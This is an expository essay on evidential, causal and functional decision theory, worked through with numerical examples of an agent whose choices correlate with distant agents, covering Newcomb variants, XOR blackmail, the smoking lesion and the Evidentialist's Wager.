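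Differences in values can also change the choice. Suppose that if Ines chooses what is best by her own values, this is evidence that 50 more distant agents will choose what is best by theirs, and that each of those choices makes the outcome 1 unit worse by her values. The clinic's lead of 3 becomes a deficit of 47. She would prefer an option that is evidence of more considerate choices elsewhere, which is the idea behind ECL.

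An agent who is unsure which decision theory is correct has another reason to consult her far preference. She might give a theory's recommendation more weight when more is at stake under that theory. MacAskill and colleagues point out that correlated agents change the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. So when the theories disagree, a large enough far region can lead her to follow EDT, even if its size doesn't change what EDT recommends.

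Or the distant agents may share her values but face a different problem, so the same act does more good where they are. Elections provide familiar examples.

### Voting where the result is not in doubt

The paper *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* applies evidential reasoning to people whose separate contributions seem to make no difference. One of its examples is a voter in New Jersey. In 2020, *The Economist* forecast that Joe Biden would win 56% to 64% of the vote there and gave him well over a 99% chance of carrying the state. Voting takes a couple of hours, and one more vote there almost certainly changes nothing. Even in a swing state, one vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, by an estimate the paper calls optimistic.

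A New Jersey voter who follows EDT also considers what her decision indicates about similar people in swing states, whom she does not influence. Suppose there are 200,000 of them and ρ is 0.005. Given that she votes, she should expect 1,000 more of them to vote. If each of those votes adds a one-in-ten-million chance of electing the better candidate, together they add a chance of about one in 10,000. She may judge this worth two hours of her time. Counting the other voters' hours need not change her mind, since their votes achieve much more than hers.

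Elections also differ from Ines's problem because the benefit comes all at once. A candidate who is 500 votes behind would win with 501 more, but one more vote makes no difference. The paper calls such goods "lumpy" and gives factory farming as another example, since farms do not cut production each time one customer buys less meat. The value of everyone's contributions is then not the sum of what each would achieve alone, and correlation can change how the options rank even among impartial agents in identical circumstances. Suppose that 1,001 people can each give up 1 unit, and that a benefit of 5,000 follows if at least 1,000 of them do. Each expects all the others to do as she does. No single contribution would then be decisive, so followers of CDT keep their unit. Followers of EDT contribute, because contributing indicates a net gain of 3,999 and keeping the unit indicates no gain.

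*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that a voter's own decision can give her further evidence about how other people will vote, despite the objection that polls and past results already tell her too much for it to add anything. Its reasons are that the result in the swing states remains uncertain, and that polls can reveal correlations as well as hide them, for instance by showing that other voters are weighing the same considerations as she is. It also cites psychological research in which people estimated a group's responses more accurately after saying how they would respond themselves.

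A stronger objection is that whatever brings her to the polls may also bring out her opponents. The paper fairly replies that the two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly, but even partial cancellation weakens the case for voting. If 900 more opponents vote alongside the 1,000 supporters, the net gain is 100 votes and the added chance falls to one in 100,000. The paper acknowledges that political polarization probably strengthens both correlations, and that it is hard to say which effect is greater.

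The paper accepts the strange consequence that, under EDT, someone who votes almost at random but has always picked the loser should vote for the worse candidate. Most people could not be in that position. For example, if one person in a group of ten always chooses differently from the other nine, each of those nine agrees with the other eight and disagrees with only one person.

### The charge of managing the news

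Many philosophers think a decision theory is mistaken if it recommends that Ines give up 50 units for 2 units of good and some encouraging evidence. On the approach in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, she should ask what would happen if she acted, and the distant agents would do the same thing either way. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis accused noncausal decision theory of "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which people seek good news about matters they can't control. According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT favors acts that provide good news "even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would".

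On the first set of numbers, where Ines ignores the distant agents' costs, she gets 2k + 2 − 50 by acting and 2k by not acting if *k* distant agents act. Acting leaves her 48 units worse off for every value of *k*. The complaint is therefore an argument from *dominance*, the principle that one should not choose an option that does worse than another in every possible state of the world.

Causalists and evidentialists agree that the dominance principle needs a restriction. A student who would prefer a free evening whether she passes or fails should not skip studying for that reason. Causalists say the principle does not apply here because studying affects whether she passes. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), says it does not apply because studying is evidence that she will pass. On his version, it does not apply to Ines either, since her acting is evidence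 about *k*. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book, concludes that dominance cannot settle the dispute because the two sides disagree about how to formulate it.

Ahmed also argues that causalists violate the principle behind their own complaint, which is that an agent is irrational if she knowingly does worse than she could have done in her situation. In his example, as Weirich describes it, a reliable predictor has put $100 in an opaque box if it foresaw one-boxing, and the transparent box is empty. Before opening anything, the agent must bet on the prediction. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A follower of CDT may take both boxes and then bet that the prediction was right, which leaves her with $25 either way. If she had taken one box and made the opposite bet, she would have had $75 either way. Weirich replies that a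 causalist can apply the principle to single choices and reject it for sequences, because an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her. This reply keeps CDT consistent but narrows the principle that made managing the news look irrational.

Another of Ahmed's cases has the same structure as Ines's problem, but many people react to it differently. Alice is highly confident that the past determines everything she does, though she also regards her choices as free. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet.

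| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **First bet** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Second bet** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is about the past, so it belongs to Alice's far region, and the payoffs are separable. Whichever bet she takes, she gets $11 more if P is true than if it is false. The first bet is $9 better than the second whether or not P is true, so under CDT she should take the first. But if she takes the first, P is almost certainly false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes the second, P is almost certainly true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks she should clearly take the second. Causalists answer that if she takes the first bet and loses $1, she would have lost $10 on the second. Weirich compares the case to Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs, where causalists still take both boxes.

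The case has led some philosophers to look for a theory between CDT and EDT. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb's problem supports CDT and that Ahmed's examples support EDT. On his account, an agent should evaluate an act by the worlds where she performs it and everything her decision does not causally affect is as it actually is. He argues that this requires evidential reasoning when she assumes that the unaffected facts determine what she does. Melissa Fusco instead defends CDT against a related dilemma from Adam Elga. She rejects an assumption in his proof about how a causalist must adapt her beliefs to the two problems he describes.

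## What links a choice to a distant outcome: evidence, self-knowledge and shared computation

The rule that led Ines to give up 50 units for 2 units of good took the correlation strength ρ as given. Most correlations between two events have a causal explanation: one event causes the other, or something earlier caused both. Neither explanation seems to fit a correlation between her choice and that of an agent beyond her cosmic horizon. If ρ is zero for all such agents, her preference about distant outcomes doesn't affect her choice, even under EDT.

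### Correlation without a shared past

Treutlein starts from a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code. What the code returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, as with the two calculators on different sides of the universe, so ρ is 1 if both machines work properly and receive the same input.

The link is weaker between agents whose reasoning is only similar. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that a distant agent reasons enough like her to reach whatever conclusion she reaches, and that otherwise its choice is independent of hers. Then ρ is 0.3. Even agents who reason differently may agree because they face a similar situation. Two students who learned different methods of long division will get the same answer, and some practical problems may have an answer that most careful thinkers would find. But Ines learns something about the others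 from her own answer only if she did not already know what it would be.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has explained correlations between choices causally. On his account, an agent's beliefs and desires cause her act, and they may also cause what someone else does or share a cause with it. He argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem. The account suits twins who grew up together, or a predictor who has studied Ines. It does not readily extend to Ines and a stranger beyond the horizon. Their regions may have a common past in the very early universe, but nothing back then settled how either of them would think about giving to a clinic. The link between identical programs is logical and requires no common cause.

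Spohn also introduced the *dependency equilibrium*, which Treutlein adapts for distant agents. It is a set of beliefs about what all the players will do, in which their acts may be correlated. Under these beliefs, each player's act has the highest expected utility of that player's options, with each option evaluated on the assumption that the player takes it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection can both be dependency equilibria in a prisoner's dilemma. Treutlein extends a theorem of Spohn's to show that if an outcome is better for some players and worse for none than an ordinary equilibrium, in which everyone chooses independently, then it is also a dependency equilibrium. The concept therefore allows many correlations but gives no way to tell which of them anyone has reason to believe in.

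### The smoking lesion

Some correlations look like poor reasons to act. In the *smoking lesion* problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking itself does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

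Suppose everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. For an agent who follows EDT and uses these statistics directly, refraining is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. These are the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, so she refrains. But whether she has the lesion was settled long ago, so she gives up $1,000 and gets only good news about her health. Critics of EDT consider this a clear mistake.

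The philosopher Ellery Eells answered in the 1980s with what became known as the *tickle defense*. The lesion can affect a deliberate choice only through what the agent wants and believes. It gives her an urge to smoke (the tickle), which she can notice before she decides. Call her probability of having the lesion, given that she has noticed the urge, *q*. Now compare two people who have the same urge, the same beliefs and the same way of deciding, only one of whom has the lesion. The lesion has no further route by which to make them choose differently, so her choice tells her nothing more about it:

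P(lesion | urge, smoke) = P(lesion | urge, refrain) = q

Her probability of cancer is then 0.01 + 0.98*q* whether or not she smokes. If *q* is 0.9, her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.108, so refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000. Smoking is better by $1,000 whatever the value of *q*. The urge is evidence of the lesion, but once she knows she has the urge, it *screens off* the lesion from her act, meaning that the act gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

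The defense assumes that she knows her own motives and that the lesion influences her only through them. If it also weakened her resolve at the last moment without her noticing, smoking would still be evidence of the lesion. Eells later extended the argument to cover what an agent learns about her inclinations as she deliberates. He also objected that the original problem is contrived, because the agent must choose without knowing what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the statistics mislead an agent who follows EDT. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The correlation must come from people who decide in some other way, so it is doubtful that it is evidence about her.

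### Self-knowledge and distant copies

The same screening off can remove a correlation with distant agents. Suppose that Ines and a thousand distant agents share one temperament, which is equally likely to be generous or not. Each agent independently pays the 50 units with probability 0.8 if the shared temperament is generous and 0.2 if it is not. Before Ines knows her temperament, paying is evidence that she is generous. The probability that any given distant agent pays is therefore 0.68 if she pays and 0.32 if she doesn't, so ρ is 0.36. Under EDT she compares 2 × 361 = 722 with 50 and pays.

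Suppose Ines already knows that she is generous. She expects about 800 of the others to pay whether or not she does, so ρ is zero, she compares 2 with 50, and she keeps her money. Her sister, who does not care about distant people, makes the same choice. If self-knowledge removed every such correlation in every choice Ines might face, her far preference would make no difference to her behavior under EDT, just as it makes none under CDT.

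But an exact copy is different. Ines may know all her motives and still not know what she will conclude from them. The copy starts from the same motives and will reach the same conclusion, so if M stands for everything she knows about her motives,

P(copy pays | M, Ines pays) = 1

P(copy pays | M, Ines does not pay) = 0

and ρ is 1. Knowing about the urge dealt with the lesion because the lesion acted before deliberation began. The copy's choice matches hers at the end of deliberation, and no fact about the start screens that off unless it also reveals the result.

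If she already knew the result and was certain that she would pay, not paying would have probability zero, and EDT could not assign a value to not paying. If she instead allowed a tiny chance that a cosmic ray might make her do the opposite of what she decided, not paying would be evidence that a ray had hit her, but not evidence about the copy. The copy would almost certainly pay either way, so ρ would be close to zero. Yudkowsky and Soares use such a ray in an argument against EDT. An agent can take $1 or $100, and she will need a $1,000 medical check if a ray has altered her choice. If she is nearly sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her, so under EDT she takes the $1.

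An evidentialist's choice is correlated with her copies' choices only while she is still deciding. Eells thought that an evidentialist who knows her own motives would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed uses the tickle defense for medical cases but still recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. They disagree about whether anything still connects the agent's choice to the prediction once she knows her motives.

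Most of the distant agents who resemble Ines fall somewhere between exact copies and strangers who share only her temperament. If introspection lowers her ρ for a thousand of them from 0.05 to 0.02, she compares 2 × 21 = 42 with 50 and no longer pays. Nobody knows how to measure how much of the correlation would remain after introspection.

### Correlations depend on what an agent believes

To estimate ρ, Ines predicts what distant agents will do if she pays and if she does not. She will either pay or not, so even an observer who could see the whole universe could check only one of these predictions. Two careful reasoners might agree on every checkable fact and still assign different values to ρ, with neither able to show that the other has made an error. With a thousand distant agents, someone who puts ρ at 0.05 compares 102 with 50 and pays, while someone who puts it at 0.01 compares 22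 with 50 and does not.

Ordinary uncertainty about mathematics is less troublesome, since someone unsure of the billionth digit of π can compute it. But if Ines does not pay, no computation will settle what her copy would have done had their shared reasoning led to paying. Agents who often lose from failed cooperation may have some incentive to estimate such counterfactuals in similar ways, though it's unclear how strong that incentive would be. Experiments also have limits, since what follows an act Ines chose by tossing a coin is poor evidence about what follows when she deliberates.

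But ρ is not arbitrary. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* (2023) treats it as something an agent can learn about, either by finding out whether another agent runs an algorithm like hers or by thinking harder about how strong a correlation their similarity supports. In one example, two agents can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test can show whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.1. Sending the money is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 if ρ is 0.5, and −$0.70 if ρ is 0.1. If both results are equally likely, sending without the test loses $0.10 on average, while taking the test and sending only if ρ is 0.5 gains $0.25 on average, minus the price of the test. Both agents should therefore take the test if it is cheap enough.

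One person's choice can be stronger evidence about another's than the reverse. In a version of another of Finnveden's cases, Ines, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others. Ines believes that her choice is evidence about Bob's, with a ρ of 0.5, but not about Carol's. Likewise, Bob believes that his choice is evidence about Carol's but not Ines's, and Carol believes that hers is evidence about Ines's but not Bob's. This could happen if each had already learned something about what one of the others did. If Ines sends money to Bob, the corresponding act for Bob is to send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Ines. If she sends it to Carol, the corresponding act for Bob is to send money to Ines, who gains $0.50 on average after paying her $1. Under EDT, Ines should therefore help Carol, who sees her own choice as evidence about Ines's, even though Ines's choice is evidence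 about Bob's.

Suppose each of them can also spend $0.10 to find out whether one of these correlations is really 1 or 0, with even odds. If Ines checks her correlation with Bob, then to the extent that Bob chooses as she does, he will check his with Carol. Half the time he will find none and send nothing, so her expected gain falls to $0.15. If she instead checks her correlation with Carol, Bob will check his with Ines. He will find a correlation in exactly the cases where her choice was evidence about his, so she gains $0.90.

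The agents should not take each other's actual choices into account when they estimate their correlation. If Carol's estimate included the fact that Ines had paid, the probability that Ines pays would be 1 whatever Carol did, and ρ would be zero. Finnveden shows that other evidence does not lower ρ on average, provided that the agents' own choices and the effects of those choices are the only things they can observe that depend on what the others do. In the first example, the two possible results average 0.3, the value each agent expected before the test.

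### Choosing the output of a function

FDT relies on a narrower relation than evidence. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behavior *subjunctively depends* on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case, as when a clerk writes down the sum displayed by a calculator in Paris. A second calculator working out the same sum in Tokyo depends on the same function, even though it receives no signal from Paris. But if both calculators happen to be pink, neither color depends on the other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

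Yudkowsky and Soares express the difference between the theories with an operation called *do*, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To apply *do* to a variable, an agent sets it to some value in her model of the world, recalculates whatever depends on it, and leaves the rest alone. If V is the worth of the outcome and F is the output of her decision procedure on her present inputs, she chooses the *a* with the highest value of

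EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(F = a))

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a model of Ines's procedure, so both her act and the prediction depend on F. Setting F to "one box" makes box B 99% likely to be full, so she takes one box. In the smoking lesion problem, her act depends on F but her cancer does not, so she smokes. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent could not both take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a follower of CDT distinguishes the two problems. Such an agent, if offered a binding commitment, would commit to taking one box if the predictor had not yet made the prediction, but would not commit to giving up smoking.

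Under FDT, a distant outcome counts only if it depends on a computation that Ines is also running. Suppose that ten distant agents run her procedure and another 990 share only her temperament, with a ρ of 0.05. If she follows EDT and has not yet examined her motives, she counts 10 + 49.5 agents besides herself, compares 2 × 60.5 = 121 with 50, and pays. If she follows FDT, she counts only the ten besides herself, compares 2 × 11 = 22 with 50, and does not pay. If she follows EDT but already knows her temperament, she no longer counts the 990 and does not pay either. The tickle defense therefore makes EDT agree with FDT about agents who share only her temperament.

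Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), the standard statement of functional decision theory (FDT) in an academic journal, presents FDT as an answer to counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory.

### XOR blackmail

A problem called *XOR blackmail* separates EDT and FDT even when the agent knows her motives perfectly. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares give, Ines has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor who never errs, and is known to be honest, finds out whether the rumor is true and predicts whether Ines would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and Ines would pay, or the house has termites and she would refuse. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".)

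| | Ines would pay | Ines would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **House is sound** | letter comes, she loses $1,000 | no letter, she loses nothing |
| **House has termites** | no letter, she loses $1,000,000 | letter comes, she loses $1,000,000 |

Suppose the letter arrives. If Ines pays, the house must be sound, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. So under EDT she pays. The link between her choice and the termites comes from the rule for sending the letter, which rules out two of the four cases, and not from her motives, so knowing exactly why she wants to pay does not help her.

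Under FDT, she considers that the output of her decision procedure affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone who pays expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while someone who refuses expects to lose $10,000, so she refuses. She also refuses under CDT, because paying would not remove any termites.

The termites are in her far region, since nothing she does now affects whether they have already damaged the house, and her losses are separable. Under EDT, her choice depends on her preference about the damage, since she would refuse if she stopped caring about it. Under FDT, she refuses either way. In Newcomb's problem, her choice depends on her preference about the contents of box B under both theories.

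Part of the disagreement is about timing. An evidentialist who chose a policy before any letter arrived would compare the same $10,990 and $10,000 and refuse to pay. She pays only if she first treats the letter as evidence and then treats her own act as further evidence.

### Far outcomes that only FDT counts

FDT also gives weight to some distant outcomes that EDT ignores. *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) describes someone deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make his life miserable, but he would still rather exist than not. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose a happy life without children is worth 100, a miserable one with them 60, and never existing 0, and that his father used the same procedure with probability ½. If the procedure's output is "no children", he has an even chance of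 never having existed, so that output is worth 50, while "children" is worth 60. FDT therefore recommends having children. EDT recommends not having them, because he already knows that he exists, so his choice doesn't change the probability that his father had children.

MacAskill presents a harsher case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ cases put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. It would have put no bomb there if it had predicted that she would take the left. Under FDT, the agent takes the left box unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her. MacAskill concludes that FDT violates the basic requirement that someone who knows for certain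 what each option will bring should take the best one.

Abram Demski, a researcher on AI and decision theory, replied that the choice looks absurd only from inside a case that almost never arises. Agents who would take the left box nearly always find no bomb and save $100. He thinks judging them by the one exception is like calling a very favorable bet irrational because it lost. This defends the policy well, but MacAskill asked about the act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the two sides as at an impasse.

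Schwarz has another explanation of why cooperation can seem rational. He suggests that an agent designed for a world like ours should follow CDT and care about other people. If a prisoner minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, she has a causal reason to stay silent, because confessing would lengthen the clone's sentence. This reason doesn't extend to people beyond the horizon, whom she can't affect, because a separable concern for them cancels under CDT.

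### When two processes run the same function

An agent who follows FDT needs to know where else her procedure runs, but MacAskill doubts that there is a fact of the matter. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" on both, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive" on the foreign one. The physical devices do not determine which description is right. On many accounts of computation, one physical process also implements many algorithms at once. Part of the American economy might match Ines's procedure under a strange enough interpretation, and she would then have to suppose that the economy varies with her choice.

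Demski answers that other theories need such facts too. For example, someone who thinks that suffering is a certain kind of computation must be able to say which physical systems perform it. He adds that the agent's view of these dependencies could be subjective, as her prior probabilities are. But he grants that a satisfactory account must not link her choice to the economy, and that further indeterminacy is a drawback.

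The agent also has to work out what would follow if her procedure returned something else. If it in fact returns "pay" on her inputs, then "it returns *refuse*" is mathematically false. Schwarz points out that everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so supposing that the procedure returns "refuse" implies both that the distant copies refuse and that they pay. He knows of no good model for supposing the impossible while keeping other beliefs coherent. It is also unclear what the agent may hold fixed, including whether a procedure that gave a different answer to this problem would still give the same answers to others. He suggests that she might instead suppose only that she is the kind of agent who pays in this situation, which could be true or false without any change to mathematics.

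Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as what a predictor would have foreseen. The comparison is imperfect because the mathematicians do not yet know which side is false, while an agent who has worked out her own decision knows which suppositions about it are false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one knows how to infer the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation, the way Pearl's methods can infer causal structure, and regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

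Demski thinks the problem would count decisively against FDT if another theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can. If physics is entirely mathematical, then asking what would happen if a physical agent acted differently may also mean supposing a mathematical falsehood. EDT has trouble when the agent is a computer program that can prove what it will do, because any other action then has probability zero. In some simplified models, the question of what would happen if the agent acted differently has a definite answer. One such model defines which outputs are possible by what the agent can and cannot prove about itself.

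How similar another process has to be is a further question. MacAskill notes that a predictor could beat chance without modeling the agent, for instance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. If this link is only a statistical association, a follower of FDT should take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of taking one box was a large part of the case for the theory. He also imagines a physical process that starts as something like the lesion and slowly becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would reverse what the agent should do under FDT. Demski accepts that taking both boxes may be right against such a crude predictor. He sees nothing special in the sudden reversal, because under any theory a small change can determine which of two nearly equal options is better.

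Distant agents probably range just as gradually from exact copies of Ines to strangers who happen to act as she does. If ten of the thousand are similar enough to count fully and the rest do not count, then under FDT she compares 22 with 50 and keeps her money. If thirty count fully, she compares 62 with 50 and pays.

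## What changes as the number of correlated agents grows: hedging, risk and infinite totals

Ines does not know how many distant agents her choice is evidence about, and she may not know which decision theory is correct. In an argument they call the Evidentialist's Wager, MacAskill and colleagues argue that if there are enough such agents, an altruist who is almost sure of CDT should still usually act as EDT recommends, because far more is at stake if EDT is right.

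### The wager

Their main example, *Moral Newcomb*, is Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. Box A holds one dose, and box B holds ten or none. The predictor is again right 99% of the time.

Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life whatever B contains, so one life is at stake. Under EDT, the expected numbers of lives saved are

one box: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9

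both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

and 8.8 lives are at stake. Suppose Ines gives EDT a credence of 1% and CDT 99%, and weights each theory's stakes by her credence in it:

for one box: 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088

for both boxes: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

She should take both. To bring the two sides level, EDT's stakes would have to be 0.99 / 0.088 = 11.25 times as large.

Other agents with boxes of their own can raise the stakes by that factor. Suppose that if Ines takes one box, each of N other agents is one percentage point more likely to do the same. By the rule for correlated agents, EDT's stakes are multiplied by 1 + 0.01N, which reaches 11.25 when N is 1,025. If N is any larger, she should take one box under EDT. CDT's stakes remain at one life whatever N is.

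MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be that many. They cite Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ more human lives. If only one in ten million of those people faced a similar choice, that would be a billion people, and with the same weak correlation a credence in EDT of about one in 88 million would be enough. At such odds the argument resembles Pascal's wager, and someone who distrusts tiny probabilities of enormous stakes may reject it. That objection is weaker when the credence is 1% and there are a thousand agents, because neither number is extreme.

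The wager works only on someone who values the lives that distant agents save. Ines's sister has the same beliefs and the same doubts about decision theory, but she does not care about distant people. For her, the stakes under EDT stay at 8.8 lives however many agents there are, so she takes both boxes. Both sisters would take one box if they were certain of EDT and two if they were certain of CDT. Ines's concern for distant people affects her choice here only because she is unsure which theory is right.

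The argument also applies to uncertainty between CDT and FDT. Someone who has rejected EDT because of XOR blackmail may still give FDT some credence, although fewer distant agents would then be relevant to their choice.

### Should anyone hedge between decision theories?

The wager assumes that an agent who is unsure which theory is correct should *hedge*, following a theory she thinks unlikely if enough is at stake under it. One might instead hold that she should do what the correct theory recommends, whichever that is.

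MacAskill and colleagues argue against this with two variants of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. Taking only the opaque box and taking both are each worth $990,000 under EDT, but taking both is better by $980,000 under CDT. Someone who is 90% sure of EDT should surely take both, since this loses her nothing under EDT. In the second variant, the transparent box is empty. The two choices are equally good under CDT, but taking only the opaque box is better by $980,000 under EDT, so someone who is 90% sure of CDT should take only the opaque box. Neither theory on its own requires both choices.

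This shows that a less credible theory may break a tie, but not that it may overrule a more credible one. For that, MacAskill and colleagues rely on intuitions about a second pair of cases. Suppose the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people feel that one should leave the gum. Now suppose the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million and the gum only if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. Taking both boxes now seems right, because under EDT only the gum is at stake. In a study that MacAskill and colleagues ran with other researchers, people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT. A convinced causalist can answer that leaving the gum in the first case is a mistake, though a very minor one.

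They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. Ines can pay $5 to read it before choosing in Moral Newcomb. Under either theory, buying the book is worse than making the choice that theory recommends without it. So if she should just follow the correct theory, she should never buy the book, but with lives at stake it seems reckless not to.

Hedging also faces a serious regress problem. To weigh EDT against CDT, Ines needs a second-order theory of how to act when she is unsure about decision theories. She should be unsure about that theory too, so she needs a third-order theory, and so on. She cannot stop the regress by being certain that the right second-order theory favors hedging, because a rival second-order theory is that she should follow whichever decision theory she finds most credible and ignore the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues concede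 that the regress is a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They also grant that it is unclear what kind of "should" applies when she is unsure about decision theories. In ethics, one can say that a person did what was rational given her doubts but not what was morally right. Decision theories are already theories of what is rational, so one can't draw that distinction in the same way.

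### One scale for both theories

Ines needs a common scale to compare stakes. MacAskill and colleagues think one is much easier to find here than it often is in ethics, where nobody agrees on how many lives saved would equal one broken promise for a person torn between utilitarianism and a theory of duties. EDT and CDT use different probabilities, but neither tells an agent what to value, so the same outcomes should have the same value under both. Where no moral theory supplies the values, MacAskill and colleagues derive a shared value function from a representation theorem, which recovers an agent's values from her preferences.

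One objection is that this choice of scale unfairly favors EDT. A similar choice would favor total utilitarianism over average utilitarianism. Suppose someone is unsure which is correct and sets the scale so that a world with one person has the same value on both views. In a world of *n* people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare then counts for *n* times as much on the total view as on the average view, so someone hedging between them would nearly always follow the total view. Some philosophers take this to show that the scale is wrong.

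MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which the shared scale favors CDT. In *Evil Twin*, box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds either $20,000 for the same charity or nothing, depending as before on a 99% reliable predictor. The chooser's evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and always chooses as she does, but he gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels the good done by a dollar given to the charity.

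The twin makes no difference to CDT's stakes, which are $10,000. Without him, EDT's stakes would be

0.99 × $20,000 − (0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $30,000) = $9,600

With him, taking one box is also evidence that the anti-charity will get $4,800 more, which leaves a net $4,800. The last column of the table gives the credence in EDT above which a hedger should take one box. This threshold is CDT's stakes divided by the sum of both theories' stakes.

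| | EDT's stakes | CDT's stakes | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral Newcomb, no other agents** | 8.8 lives | 1 life | 10.2% |
| **Moral Newcomb, 1,025 agents at ρ = 0.01** | 99 lives | 1 life | 1% |
| **Charity boxes, no twin** | $9,600 | $10,000 | 51% |
| **Charity boxes, evil twin** | $4,800 | $10,000 | 68% |

So the shared scale does not favor EDT in every possible world. But MacAskill and colleagues expect cases like this one to be rare, since anyone whose choice is correlated with one other person's is probably correlated with very many people's. With ten evil twins, the $9,600 in favor of taking one box would become $38,400 in favor of taking both, and EDT's stakes would again be the larger. This reply attributes the swamping to beliefs about the population of correlated agents instead of to the scale, so it will not satisfy a critic who objects to the swamping itself.

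### Agents who choose the opposite

An evil twin makes the same choice as Ines but has opposite values, whereas an *anti-correlated* agent tends to take two boxes when she takes one. If the anti-correlated agent shared her values, her taking one box would be bad news about his choice.

MacAskill and colleagues presume that Ines is typical, and so that anti-correlated agents are a minority. They add that even a reader who doubts this should not assume that correlated and anti-correlated agents cancel out, because an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If anti-correlated agents were the majority, EDT would recommend taking both boxes in Moral Newcomb, even to someone certain of EDT, and the stakes would still be far higher under EDT than under CDT. EDT would be indifferent, leaving the decision to CDT, only if the two groups were equal in number, with Ines counted among the correlated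 agents.

The appeal to coincidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose Ines thinks it equally likely that her taking one box is evidence of ten million more distant one-boxers or of ten million fewer. The numbers are then certain not to balance, but the expected difference is zero, so EDT's stakes for her remain the original 8.8 lives. To follow the wager, she needs a reason, even a slight one, to think one direction more likely than the other. If she gives the favorable direction a probability of 50.1%, she should expect 20,000 more one-boxers, and EDT's stakes rise to about 176,000 lives. The wager therefore depends on the presumption that Ines is typical, though that presumption needs to be only barely convincing.

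### Risk aversion among many agents

A large number of correlated agents can also change how Ines should treat risk. Suppose she can either save one person from drowning for certain, or spin a roulette wheel with 37 pockets and save 38 people if it lands on 0. Spinning it saves about 1.03 people on average, but many people would choose the certain rescue.

Ordinary expected utility theory can represent such caution by having each additional life add less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of lives saved, the wheel is worth √38 / 37, or about 0.17, and the certain rescue is worth 1. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* instead gives improvements less weight when they are improbable. If the weight is the square of the probability, the wheel is worth 38 / 37², or about 0.03.

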